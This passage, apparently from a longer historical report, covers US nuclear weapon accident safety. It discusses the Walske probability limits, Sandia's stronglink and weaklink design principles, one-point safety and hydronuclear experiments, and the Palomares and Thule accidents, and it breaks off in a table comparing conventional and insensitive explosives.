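The "always" half of the requirement was never this demanding. In the early 1950s a committee on weapon reliability relaxed the original goal of one dud in 50,000 to one in 100, although its members accepted that only war could verify the figure for a complete weapon. By the same rule, about 300 consecutive successful trials would support a limit of one in 100, and many components can be tested that many times. Supporting a safety limit of one in a million would take 10,000 times as many trials.

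Wolfgang estimates that verifying a one-in-a-million failure rate by destroying parts in a laboratory would take tens or hundreds of thousands of them, far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. By the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence would require testing about three million parts without a single failure. Sandia eventually made the task more manageable by limiting the failure rate of each of two separate safety systems to one in 1,000, which helps only if the two fail independently.

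Even the 9% bound makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it treats 32 different events as 32 trials of the same experiment. Bombs of many designs fell into the sea, burned on runways, broke up on mountainsides or came down by parachute. If, to take an extreme case, one accident in 50 were of a kind that always set off the weapon and the other 49 were harmless, the chance of getting through 32 accidents without an explosion would still be about 52%.

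The bound also applies only if future accidents resemble past ones. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber skidded off an icy runway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. Its bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination that Wolfgang says the designers had not anticipated. No earlier accident could have provided evidence about it. Stevens, who was at Sandia at the time, recalls no particular concern in the weapon development groups there about what such accidents did to the hardware.

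Counting accidents without a nuclear detonation also discards information. Goldsboro counts the same as an accident in which a bomb lands undamaged with every switch untouched, though Goldsboro gave engineers far more reason to worry. According to Weaver, the safety department that Sandia set up in 1968 concluded that there had been too few weapon accidents, and that the range of possible accidents was too large, for any meaningful calculation.

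### Numbers from a diagram

Even if there were too few accidents to count, engineers could try to calculate the chance of a detonation from the weapon's parts, using a fault tree. They give each basic failure at the bottom of the tree a probability, then work upwards, multiplying where several failures must occur together and adding where any one of them is enough. The result at the top is the chance of a detonation.

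Sandia's technical advisers to the military's safety study groups had to work through elaborate analyses of this kind, and they told Stevens how frustrating they found it. The final probabilities were usually one in ten billion or smaller, and he thought accident data clearly could not support them. The multiplication was correct, but the inputs were partly judgement, and multiplying many guesses gives a very small number even when none of them is very small.

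Sandia tested the method on an imaginary electric kitchen stove, which was simpler than a weapon and gave the project its name, HOTPOINT. The stove's switches were a reasonable stand-in for those of early nuclear weapons, and its wiring diagram was not secret. In 1961 Sandia had hired Mathematica, a company founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to write a computer program for the probability equations of complex electromechanical systems, and Sandia's own staff later began a second program. When Stevens's department later adapted the program to safety, preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer produced more potential failure paths than anyone could have examined. Engineers could simplify the stove until the program could handle it, but the answer then depended on what they left out.

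The more serious weakness was in the diagrams. A fault tree for an electrical system starts from a drawing of which points are connected. Between 1969 and 1972 Sandia heated and burned the materials inside its weapons to see whether the drawing would still be accurate in a fire, and found that it would not. The plastics that insulated the circuits charred, and the char conducted electricity. Every combination of circuit board and plastic casing that the engineers tested had a range of temperatures and times in which they had to expect short circuits between wires that the drawing showed as unconnected. A tree built from the original drawing had no branches for these connections, so the calculation in effect gave them a probability of zero.

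One of the circuit boards came from the warhead for the Walleye, a guided bomb whose development had just finished. Sandia's management asked for production to stop and for the military to return about five units it had already received, and engineers added fuses to the design. The safety department also filled a room with scorched boards, wires and switches to show Sandia's managers and visiting officials. Weaver reports that the results shocked even the safety engineers.

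The Army ran into the same problem with Safeguard, its system for shooting down incoming missiles. Since 1960 a Defense Department directive had required "positive measures" to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield, but it did not quantify them. In May 1972 the Army's own safety committee decided unanimously that the equipment connecting Safeguard's warheads to their missiles did not meet this standard. The project office challenged the finding and in July presented its case to Walske at the Pentagon.

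One of the Army's slides showed a safety limit looser than one in a million. The briefer explained that one in a million still applied to the warhead alone, but that the Army had allowed a higher probability for the complete system. Walske objected that he had never intended this, then asked whether the evidence supported even the looser limit. When nobody answered, Stevens told him that the Army's estimate might hold in normal environments but that the hardware was unpredictable in accidents. Stevens knew but did not say that the estimate came from a program written by a former member of Sandia's reliability group, which had dealt only with normal environments. The chairman of the Army's safety committee then added that his members applied the directive's wording and did not recognise the numerical limits, and Stevens writes that Walske grimaced.

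Walske ordered a special assessment. Jack Hickman, an analyst from Stevens's department, found that a single electrical fault could set off the launch functions of Sprint, one of Safeguard's two missiles. The result would have been an accidental launch, not a nuclear detonation, but the Army's calculation had not revealed the fault. Hickman found it using Sandia's new data on how materials behave in accidents.

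In the mid-1970s a formal review of the whole stockpile ran into a similar problem. By Brodie's account, the reviewers could not predict the chance of a nuclear detonation in certain abnormal environments, and could not even show analytically "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". So they could not use the Walske criteria to establish whether a weapon was safe enough. Stevens lists among the principles that guided Sandia's work that a design should earn no credit for being safer than the agreed threshold, so that designers could compete on cost, size and weight. The reviewers' difficulty undermines that principle, which makes sense only if somebody can tell which designs have reached the threshold.

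Stevens had stopped relying on such calculations by then. Around 1970 he and his counterpart at Sandia's Livermore site, Don Gregson, agreed not to put probabilities on their nuclear safety analyses, though engineers still used fault trees to set out the logic of how a system could fail. Stevens wanted to lay a weapon's safety parts on a table, state in advance how each would behave in a fire or a crash, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. His staff began asking whether a system would behave in a fire as they had predicted, rather than just how it would behave, which required parts simple enough to predict.

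## How do Sandia's design principles keep a weapon safe in an accident nobody foresaw?

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing in an exercise alert at Bunker Hill. As it tried to turn onto the runway, the aircraft ahead increased power. The jet blast, ice and the B-58 pilot's use of the throttle sent the bomber sliding off the taxiway. Its left landing gear ran over a light fixture, grazed a concrete base and hit a concrete box around an electrical manhole, and the aircraft caught fire. Parts of the five weapons burned. According to the official summary, which Donnell reprints, contamination stayed in the immediate area of the crash.

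Nothing in the summary suggests that any of the five came close to a nuclear explosion. Wolfgang thinks the accident mattered because of its unplanned mixture of ice and fire. He concludes that engineers needed a systematic way to build safety into a weapon, because designing for particular conditions would always leave some out.

They could have added "cold, then fire" to their list of conditions, but a longer list would not have been enough. Donnell explains that a single accident can bring fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, at once or one after another, and he argues that designers should assume the worst possible order. Those four and extreme cold can follow one another in 120 different orders, without counting differences in how severe each one is or which side of the weapon it strikes.

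The old approach also relied on the belief that damage tends to make a weapon safer. Engineers expected soldered joints to melt in a fire and break the circuit. They also expected that if a live wire touched the weapon's metal structure, this fault to ground would drain the current away and leave a dud. From 1968 a Sandia group under Stan Spray tested such beliefs by heating, burning and crushing components. Its best-known finding was that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity. According to Weaver, it also found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch and that an impact could force a switch closed. Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* how melted solder could flow back and reconnect the broken circuit.

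A fault to ground was no more dependable, since it could cause further damage that nobody could predict. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of the old assumptions had no technical basis. In their view, the fundamental mistake was relying on insulation charred or solder melted in the accident to keep the weapon safe, when engineers could have deliberately built a safety device.

### A small region instead of a long list

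Between 1968 and 1972, Sandia's engineers developed a different approach, which became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). They would enclose the few parts essential to a nuclear detonation, such as the detonators and the circuits that fire them, in one small region and make that region respond predictably in any accident, rather than try to predict how the whole weapon would behave. Everything outside the region could char, short-circuit or send a signal at the wrong moment. Plummer and Greenwood stress that the region has to stay safe even when premature signals reach it, and that its designers don't need a precise description of the accident.

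Some elements of Sandia's principles already existed in 1967, when its staff listed ten design guidelines in an article for the Air Force, which Stevens reproduces. The guidelines included isolating signals, ensuring that a failed component left the weapon safe, and using "unique" arming signals. But "unique" then meant that a device sensed a condition supposed to occur only in a real delivery, and the Goldsboro accident had already shown that a bomber breaking apart could produce such conditions.

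Donnell defines the new goal, "assured safety", as keeping compatible energy away from the critical parts of a working weapon until the weapon is permanently unable to detonate. Compatible energy is energy of a kind and amount that could set the weapon off. The definition doesn't list accidents, so a design can meet it in an accident no one has described.

Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, sets out a procedure in which each step deals with a problem left by the one before:

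1. Make the weapon respond to nothing except the correct sequence of intended energy and signals.
2. Where some part could still respond to stray energy, put a barrier around it.
3. The barrier also keeps out the energy needed for authorised use, so build a door into it that opens only for the intended signal.
4. Any barrier or door will fail if the accident is severe enough, so make an essential part of the weapon fail first.

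Step 1 relies on the principle Sandia calls incompatibility, step 2 on isolation and step 4 on inoperability. The door in step 3 is a stronglink, which relies on both isolation and incompatibility. Wolfgang calls isolation "first among equals", while Brewer starts with incompatibility because it determines what needs isolating. Both arrive at the same hardware, so they differ mainly over where a designer should begin.

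### The barrier and its door

The walls of the protected volume, called the exclusion region, form a Faraday cage, a closed metal shell that keeps out external electric currents and fields. Donnell notes that there is always some leakage. Designers therefore also choose forms of energy for arming and firing that an accident is unlikely to supply, so that a small leak does no harm. Wolfgang's example of a form to avoid is three-phase power at 440 volts, a common commercial supply.

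Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe and also useless. A stronglink is the way through. It is a rugged switch that forms part of the wall until the right signal arrives, and it has four elements:

- a driver, usually a motor or a solenoid (an electromagnet that pushes or pulls a rod), which supplies movement;
- a pattern discriminator, a mechanism that checks whether the movements come in the right order;
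- an energy control element, such as a set of electrical contacts, which opens the path into the exclusion region;
- a monitor that reports the state of the switch.

Simple currents can still move a stronglink's drivers, as they could move the arm/safe switch at Goldsboro. But its two independent drivers must move in a set pattern, called the unique signal and often 24 steps long, before the discriminator releases the energy control element. After a wrong step, most stronglinks lock permanently, and no later signal can reset them.

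If each of the 24 steps can be one of two kinds, there are 2²⁴ possible patterns, so a source that produced steps at random would have about one chance in 16.8 million of matching the right one on its first attempt. A thousand attempts would raise the chance to about one in 17,000, so locking the device after one error adds a great deal of protection. Accidents aren't random in this way, though. A loose wire knocking against a live one might send a long run of similar pulses, so engineers study each candidate pattern to make sure that damaged machinery is unlikely to produce it. Plummer and Greenwood put the chance of an accidental match at far less than one in a million.

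According to Weaver, the weapon does not store the signal until the crew deliberately arms it. If it held a copy, an accident would only have to release that copy, and a 24-step pattern would offer no more protection than a single step.

This protection can work against the "always" requirement. A stronglink that locks after one wrong step in a fire will also lock if faulty equipment garbles a genuine order, and then the weapon is a dud. Stronglinks are also hard to build. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, the manager Marcus Craig explains that the laboratory uses mechanical parts because they are highly predictable in an accident. But one stronglink for the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead, has 250 pieces, which workers assemble by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

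### Guarding against chance and against people

The unique signal protects against a weapon being armed by chance, while the secret code of a permissive action link protects against people, such as a thief or an officer acting without orders. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by a higher authority. American engineers developed these locks in the early 1960s, chiefly for weapons stationed with NATO allies.

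Codes and unique signals need different properties. A code has to be secret, and whoever controls it has to change it if it leaks. A unique signal needs no secrecy, because publishing the pattern does not make a fire any more likely to produce it. It does need careful study, which would have to be repeated each time the pattern changed. A thief guessing at random would be no more likely to try 24 identical steps than any other sequence, but a single chattering relay could produce them in a crash, so they would make a terrible unique signal. Even an excellent unique signal gives no protection against a person who has read it in a manual and has the equipment to send it.

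Sandia had a policy of keeping nuclear safety separate from control over the weapon's use, and Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager, defended it in 1967. After the Palomares accident, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller had proposed considering a mechanical safety feature inside the weapon, and Livermore had offered a candidate. Howard wrote to Teller that approving it would in effect mix the two, and he urged careful thought before anyone changed the policy. Stevens still considered the letter relevant when he wrote his history in 2001.

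One good reason to keep safety and use control separate is that commanders may release codes early in a crisis so that crews are ready, and bombers are then more likely to be in the air with weapons on board. If the code also opened the safety device, the weapons would lose their protection against crashes just when crashes became more likely. Donnell, however, believes that fully integrating safety and use control in a coherent way would significantly improve surety. The two positions are compatible if integration means designing the systems together but giving each its own lock, since one fault in a shared lock could defeat both.

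### Parts that fail first

Jet fuel and rocket propellant burn hot enough to weaken even exotic alloys, so a long fire will eventually breach the barrier and the stronglinks. Designers therefore include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and that fails at a much lower level of heat or stress. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the electrical energy for firing the detonators. Its makers use materials that melt at a fairly low temperature, so a fuel fire ruins it while the stronglinks are still intact.

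Wolfgang compares this to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube melts early in a fire and lets the water flow. The tube is useful only because it melts long before the steel sprinkler head does.

A weaklink must fail permanently as well as early. Melted solder also broke circuits in a fire, but it could reconnect them as it moved, so engineers choose a weaklink that cannot recover when it cools. They also base its behaviour on a basic physical property, such as a melting point, because a material melts at the same temperature whether the heat comes from jet fuel or a source nobody foresaw.

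### A power line, then a fire

Wolfgang works through a published example with an imaginary warhead. A signal from the missile has to pass an ordinary safety switch and then two stronglinks, which he draws as a combination lock and a padlock. Behind them is the weaklink, drawn as an ice cream bar, which must be intact for the weapon to fire. The safety switch and the two stronglinks each have at most one chance in 1,000 of opening the path too early.

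| Situation | Ordinary switch | Two stronglinks | Weaklink | Highest chance of detonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal handling and storage | Holds | Hold | Intact | 1 in a billion |
| Accident with a live power line | Destroyed and bypassed | Hold | Intact | 1 in a million |
| Power line and fire | Destroyed and bypassed | Hold at first, then fail | Melts before they fail | 1 in a million |

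In normal handling, an ordinary switch and two stronglinks each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is one in a billion, which is the Walske limit. When a vehicle carrying the warhead crashes and brings down a power line, the analyst assumes that the ordinary switch is useless and counts only the stronglinks. The chance that both fail is one in a million, which is Walske's limit for accidents. The weaklink doesn't help in this case because, without a fire, it stays cold and intact.

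In a fire, the safety claim can no longer rest on a one-in-1,000 chance of failure for each stronglink, because heat eventually softens both. By then the weaklink has melted, so current that gets past the stronglinks cannot fire the weapon. Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race. Wolfgang compares the weaklink to ice cream that has to melt before a steel lock, the stronglink, begins to soften.

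In the last row, the switches have failed, so multiplying their failure rates can't give one in a million. The figure depends on the weaklink failing before the stronglinks in all but one in a million such fires. That requires a wide margin between their failure temperatures, and both parts to be heated alike. If flames heat only one side of a warhead, a stronglink there could soften while the weaklink, a capacitor on the other side, stays cool. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge this problem in the first generation of devices, from the early 1970s. The capacitor was not always close to the stronglink, and a local hot spot could defeat the stronglink before the capacitor had failed permanently.

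A thermal weaklink also gives no protection in a crash without a fire, because it stays cold and keeps working even if the impact tears the barrier open. Weaver reports that designs typically include at least a thermal weaklink and that ENDS encourages other kinds, such as parts that fail when crushed. Without these other kinds, a weapon in a crash with no fire has to rely on the barrier and the stronglinks surviving the impact.

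### Eleven in a million

The first two rows of Wolfgang's example depend on the fourth principle, independence. The chance that any two failures A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given that A has happened. If the failure of one stronglink doesn't affect the other, the second chance stays at one in 1,000, and the chance that both fail is one in a million.

In *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, Brewer (2014) defines two parts as independent if learning the state of one gives no information about the likely state of the other. Independence is hard to achieve in a crash, because an engineer who learns that one stronglink has failed should infer that the crash was probably violent and that the other stronglink is more likely to have failed too.

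A little dependence does a lot of damage to the result. Suppose that 1% of each stronglink's failures come from a cause that defeats both at once:

- Shared failures are 1% of one in 1,000, which is ten in a million.
- Separate failures remain at 99% of one in 1,000 for each stronglink. Multiplied together, they give just under one in a million.
- The total is about eleven in a million, eleven times the Walske limit.

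Ten of the eleven chances in a million come from the shared cause, so adding or improving stronglinks helps less than it appears to. A third stronglink vulnerable to the same cause would only reduce the total from eleven in a million to ten. Making each of the two stronglinks ten times more reliable would reduce it to about one in a million if 1% of failures still had a shared cause, compared with one in a hundred million if the stronglinks failed independently.

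To bring the total down to two in a million without improving the stronglinks, engineers would have to ensure that shared causes accounted for only one in 1,000 stronglink failures. They could not confirm this by testing, because a stronglink that fails once in 1,000 trials would fail from a shared cause only about once in a million trials. Designers therefore have to look for shared causes by examining the design.

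In a common-cause failure, parts can fail in different ways at once. In Brewer's example, lightning strikes a system and makes one part short-circuit, another burn, another melt and another move to an unsafe position. Human error can be a common cause too, as when a maintenance worker following a faulty procedure leaves three identical valves open.

Brewer's main remedy is to make the safeguards different from each other. Designers can use different materials, energies and methods of operation, put the parts on opposite sides of a barrier, and assign them to separate design teams. They can also use timing, as in one of Brewer's illustrations, where one interlock moves only under a slow, sustained push and another springs back unless it is operated very quickly. A single jolt is unlikely to defeat both. In the W76-1, one stronglink is electrical and the other magnetic. A third safeguard, a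 launch accelerometer, closes its circuits only if the missile's flight begins as it should.

Brewer also suggests a check for hidden links between two safeguards. The designer imagines changing the signal or energy that opens one and asks whether the other would have to change too. If so, the two are probably linked.

### What the confidence rests on

One of Brewer's slides is titled "Nuclear Safety is Asserted". Even the easier target of one in 1,000 for each subsystem is hard to confirm by testing. He estimates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that a single subsystem meets the target under one subset of conditions. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests. For three subsystems and, say, ten subsets of conditions, even 50% confidence would take 21,000.

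Tests can show that a particular stronglink locks after a wrong input, or that a particular capacitor fails at a certain temperature. Laboratories also test samples from the stockpile to destruction. But Donnell writes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety, because accident tests destroy expensive hardware, facilities to reproduce some conditions don't exist, and no number of tests would cover every possible accident.

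Computer analysis covers more cases. Engineers simulate the heat, mechanical stress and electrical behaviour of a weapon in many kinds of accident, and use physical tests to check and adjust the models. They still use fault trees, mainly to find parts in which a single fault could defeat a safeguard, so that factories can control those parts more strictly. But a model can simulate only the accidents that its user specifies.

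The strongest support for safety in an accident nobody foresaw is a physical argument, for example that a capacitor containing a certain plastic cannot work above a certain temperature. The argument applies only if the part contains that plastic, and a factory could change that by switching suppliers. Donnell therefore lists tighter checks on materials and manufacturing among the requirements for safety-critical parts.

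Independence depends on judgement more than the other principles do. Brewer accepts that where data are sparse, engineers can only judge case by case whether one failure is likely to influence another, and he warns against relying on independence without a rigorous technical basis. Stevens objected that analysts who multiply probabilities often fail to carry the uncertainty in each figure through to the result. If two stronglinks each fail three times in 1,000 instead of once, the combined probability rises from one in a million to nine in a million, before accounting for shared causes.

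So the numbers Stevens distrusted became design targets again, with better support than the old fault trees had provided. Weaver claims that a properly implemented design can meet the Walske limits "regardless of the accident type encountered". Wolfgang says only that it may also protect against scenarios engineers have not thought of. Wolfgang's wording fits the evidence better, because the physical arguments also apply to unforeseen accidents, but the exact figure of one in a million depends on a judgement about independence.

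### Where the protection is thinnest

The detonators sit around the chemical explosive, outside the sealed unit that produces the firing energy, so their cables have to pass through a barrier to reach them. An accident that exposed the cables could put energy into them directly, bypassing the stronglinks. Plummer and Greenwood write that Livermore developed a stronglink at the detonator for this reason. It holds a small explosive pellet out of line, so the detonator cannot set off the main charge until the right pattern moves the pellet into place. By 1998 only two types of weapon had it.

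Very high voltage is another threat because it can jump the gap between open electrical contacts. Sandia addressed this with a magnetic stronglink, which lets energy cross only when its mechanism moves pieces of magnetic material into position between two halves of a transformer. The last weapon to enter the stockpile before the end of the Cold War used two of these stronglinks.

Lack of space limits these remedies. Ideally, each of the two stronglinks would have its own type of weaklink and pass on energy in its own way, but Plummer and Greenwood concede that there is not always room for this. If both stronglinks depend on the same capacitor as their weaklink, anything that keeps the capacitor cool in a fire removes the backup for both. The oldest weapons had no unique-signal stronglinks and little or no room to add them.

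Brewer sorts the ways stray energy could detonate a weapon into three "doors". At the front door, the weapon's own power source fires the detonators. At the side door, another source fires them, such as current on a damaged cable. At the back door, heat or impact sets off the chemical explosive directly, and the detonators play little or no part. Stronglinks, barriers and electrical weaklinks guard the front and side doors. At Palomares and Thule the explosive went off through the back door, which no switch in those bombs could have prevented.

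## How was the explosive inside the weapon made safer after Palomares and Thule?

Stronglinks and barriers keep an accident from firing the detonators, but they don't stop heat or a blow from setting off the chemical explosive directly, as happened to American hydrogen bombs at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Designers had two defences. They could arrange the nuclear parts so that an accidental explosion would give no nuclear yield, which the laboratories had been working on since the mid-1950s. They could also make the explosive itself much harder to set off, but weapons with such an explosive did not reach the stockpile until 1979.

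### One-point safety

An accident usually sets off the explosive in one place, such as where a fragment hits it or where a fire has made it hottest. The resulting one-sided explosion should produce little or no nuclear yield, but whether it does depends on the design.

In April 1968, a month after his letter on accidental detonations, Walske sent the Atomic Energy Commission a separate standard for detonation of the explosive at a single point. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. As with his limit for accidents, this probability is calculated assuming the event has happened. Because the standard covers any point, a weapon has to meet it even at its most dangerous point.

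One-point tests tended to give extreme results. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history of work at Los Alamos, explains that a safe design gave essentially no yield, while an unsafe one might give a yield equal to tons of TNT. The four-pound limit could have been set anywhere between the two and still sorted most designs in the same way.

### Tests that checked the wrong point

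Early weapons needed no such standard because a separate capsule or some other mechanical arrangement kept the nuclear material from coming together. The compact designs that the laboratories first tested in 1955 made those arrangements much harder and sometimes impossible. Computers and physics models were also too crude to predict what a one-sided explosion would do to these designs, so the only way to find out was to build the device, set off its explosive at one point and measure the yield.

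Los Alamos fired 29 tests of the new designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series. More than a third were safety tests, some of which gave a significant yield. By early 1958 people as far away as Los Angeles were asking about fallout, and Hollywood had complained of spoiled film.

President Eisenhower then announced that American testing would stop on 31 October 1958. The laboratories devoted almost all of their last test series, in September and October, to one-point safety. Some designs passed and others failed, and when testing stopped nobody understood why. Production of the designs that had passed went ahead.

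In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, of the Los Alamos group that designed these weapons, reported that in the old test results the outcome seemed to depend critically on where the detonation began. Passing a test therefore showed only that a weapon was safe at the point the testers had chosen. They warned that several weapons the military already held, or was about to receive, might not be one-point safe. Four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 were now in doubt. The military halted production of some and severely restricted the handling of others.

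### Thirty-five small experiments

Los Alamos could redesign the weapons or use mechanical safing, a device inside the weapon that prevents a nuclear yield until someone arms the weapon. The laboratory considered mechanical safing very undesirable, and in some important cases it was not feasible. Thorn and Westervelt do not give all the reasons, but a mechanism that has to move out of the way before the weapon can work could fail and make the weapon a dud. Redesign seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out.

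Hydronuclear experiments got around this problem by using real explosive and real nuclear material, but far too little of the material for a nuclear explosion. The first firing in a series uses so little nuclear material that no chain reaction can occur. The experimenters add a little more each time until they detect a reaction that is beginning to multiply, and from this they work out how the complete weapon would behave.

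Los Alamos proposed such a series on 26 August 1959. Its director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff be confident that the work was honest and that the president understood its full implications. Eisenhower approved it at the end of December, on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. His administration held that experiments this small were not nuclear weapon tests under the moratorium. It planned to prepare an announcement in case one became necessary, but not to publish it straight away. Few people outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a 1976 memoir.

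The first experiment took place underground at a remote site at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed within a month. The team then repeated the experiments on the same weapon with the detonation starting at a different point, a step the 1950s tests had shown to be essential. By April the team had answered the most urgent questions, and the largest nuclear release so far was about a thousandth of a pound. Los Alamos fired 35 experiments before the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and Livermore fired fewer in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos yield was four-tenths of a pound, a tenth of what Walske's standard would later allow.

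The experiments were better at finding problems than at fixing them. A safer version of the first weapon happened to have had a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so the laboratory could refit the existing weapons with confidence. Results for another weapon, which was about to enter production, were discouraging. The designers could now specify a safe version, but they had never tested it at full yield and could not be sure how powerful it would be. It could not enter service until testing resumed, and it took a long series of nuclear tests to make the design both safe and adequate.

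Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a test ban. They were writing for a weapons laboratory with an interest in continued testing, but their account supports this conclusion, since a tested replacement for the first weapon was available only by luck. It also supports the opposite lesson, because the tests had missed the fault that Osborne and Sayer found, and they found it while testing was suspended, when the designers finally had time to study the results.

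### What the one-in-a-million claim rested on

*Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991), a Livermore physicist's report to Congress, describes how the laboratories later certified a design. They simulated detonations starting at different points, picked the point that looked most dangerous, and set off a real device at that point in a nuclear test. The test result decided whether the design was one-point safe. Kidder thought the simulations were a valuable guide but still too rudimentary to certify a weapon by themselves.

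No series of this kind could show by counting that the failure rate was as low as one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, even a hundred tests without a nuclear yield would only support an upper limit of about three in a hundred. The claim depended instead on the physical argument that if detonation at the worst point gives less than four pounds, detonation at any other point should give less still. The remaining doubt is whether the analysts have found the worst point and whether every production weapon will behave like the one they tested.

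The choice of point turned out to be unreliable. Until the late 1980s the simulations were two-dimensional, though a real accident happens in three dimensions. Faster computers then made three-dimensional calculations possible. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, reports that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading, and that for some warheads in the stockpile the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the laboratories had believed. This was the second time in thirty years that better analysis had undermined confidence in weapons already in service. The panel named the warheads only in a classified section.

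Drell's panel saw "nothing magic" in figures such as one in a million or four pounds. It thought the important thing was to be confident of having met them, but that nobody could confirm such small probabilities quantitatively for every contingency. It advised finding the largest sources of risk and looking for technology that would remove them.

Kidder also objected to Walske's requirement that one-point safety be inherent in the nuclear design, without help from a safing device. Designers could still add mechanical safing, but it did not count toward meeting the standard. Kidder argued that a warhead that met the rule could be more dangerous than one that broke it. An inherently one-point-safe weapon gives a large nuclear yield if its explosive accidentally goes off near several detonators at almost the same moment. Mechanical safing protects against that as well as against an explosion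 at a single point, and American weapons had used it successfully for more than twenty years. He wanted the government to reconsider the requirement.

His case is strong for accidents, but the rule has a reason behind it. Inherent safety cannot jam, corrode or be left in the wrong position, while a safety device has to work when needed and then stop interfering. Using both would give better protection but make the weapon more complicated.

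### Palomares

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 and its refuelling tanker collided high above Palomares, a village on the south-east coast of Spain, and both aircraft crashed. Four of the 11 crew members survived. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs:

- Two hit the ground and their chemical explosive detonated, scattering plutonium.
- One came down on land without exploding, and a recovery team found it there.
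- One fell into the sea, where the search for it lasted until 7 April, 80 days after the crash.

According to Weaver, the Pentagon showed reporters the bomb recovered from the sea, hoping to end the bad press.

American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, which the official summary describes as slightly contaminated, and shipped it to the United States for storage. Spanish officials monitored the work. Some contaminated soil remained, and in 2015 the American and Spanish governments signed a statement of intent to deal with it.

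Neither explosion produced a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt credit the hydronuclear programme, because the bombs were among those that Los Alamos had refitted. They write that a significant nuclear yield would have been over a thousand times as likely without the change, but they give no calculation. If the refitted bomb only just met the later limit of one in a million, the original would have had a chance of more than one in 1,000 each time its explosive went off at one point. Spain would probably still have escaped a nuclear explosion, but that risk is alarming for bombs that flew over Europe every day. Thorn and Westervelt may not have been working closely from the accident records, since they count only one bomb whose explosive detonated and Weaver counts two.

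### Thule and the end of airborne alert

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice while approaching Thule Air Base in Greenland. Weaver puts the crash about seven miles from the runway and Wolfgang about 11. Six of the seven crew members survived. The accident destroyed all four hydrogen bombs on board and spread plutonium over the ice.

During the four-month clean-up, crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and wreckage, enough to cover a football field about four feet deep. According to the official summary, an unknown amount of contamination had dispersed, but later samples from the area gave normal readings.

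People argued for years about whether all four bombs were accounted for. In 2008 the BBC reported that the Air Force had left one under the ice. A Danish study of the declassified records concluded the following year that no bomb was missing, which agrees with the official account that the accident destroyed all four.

Whether the clean-up harmed the workers' health has been harder to settle. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, complained in its 1995 *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that nobody had studied illness and death among the clean-up crews. In 2022 Congress added veterans of the Palomares and Thule operations to the groups whose members can claim benefits for certain cancers without proving that radiation caused them. The change did not establish how much plutonium each person had taken in.

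The government cancelled airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. According to Wolfgang, Palomares and Thule are the only two American accidents that spread nuclear material widely, and both involved bombers on airborne alert flights. The House Armed Services Committee panel found that no accident had dispersed plutonium from an American weapon in the 22 years after Thule. Ending the flights at once made crashes with bombs on board far rarer, but it did not make the bombs any safer in a crash.

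### No yield, but plutonium over the countryside

Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a short reply to Congress written the year before his longer report, called the nuclear safety record of American weapons "perfect" and their overall safety record "remarkably good". Palomares and Thule largely account for the difference. Six bombs exploded or burned in those crashes. One-point safety worked and none produced a nuclear yield, but plutonium still spread.

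The six bombs also add little to the evidence for one-point safety. Even if each counts as a fair trial, six trials without a nuclear yield rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance of nuclear yield above about 39% per bomb. The laboratories' tests and calculations had to provide the assurance that the next bomb would behave the same way.

Plutonium contamination is much worse if a weapon's explosive detonates than if it only burns. A fire leaves mostly larger particles, which people seldom breathe in and which pass quickly through the gut if swallowed. A detonation turns the metal into particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, small enough to drift downwind and lodge in the lungs. The House panel estimated that one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres if its explosive detonated, and about one square kilometre if it only burned. Estimates of the cost of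 cleaning up the larger area varied greatly but started at around half a billion dollars.

Officials had recognised the danger of plutonium dispersal long before the accidents. Stevens traces the concern at Sandia to 1956, and American and British scientists ran joint field tests on dispersal in 1963. But the Walske criteria set no limit on it. In October 1990 the Department of Energy issued a rule requiring "positive measures" against dispersal, but it set no numerical limit either. The panel reported that a study was under way on whether to set one.

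One-point safety doesn't protect people downwind from plutonium, because it only limits the nuclear yield once the explosive has detonated. To prevent plutonium dispersal, engineers had to keep the explosive from detonating in an accident.

### An explosive that is hard to set off

Insensitive high explosives are mostly based on a compound called TATB. Its flat molecules bond strongly to their neighbours in sheets, so it takes a lot of heat to break them down. The sheets can also slide over one another on impact, so the energy is less likely to concentrate in a small hot spot and start a detonation.

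Livermore gave the Drell panel figures comparing the two kinds of explosive, and Kidder reprints them:

| What it takes to cause a detonation | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest explosive charge | About a thousandth of an ounce | More than four ounces |
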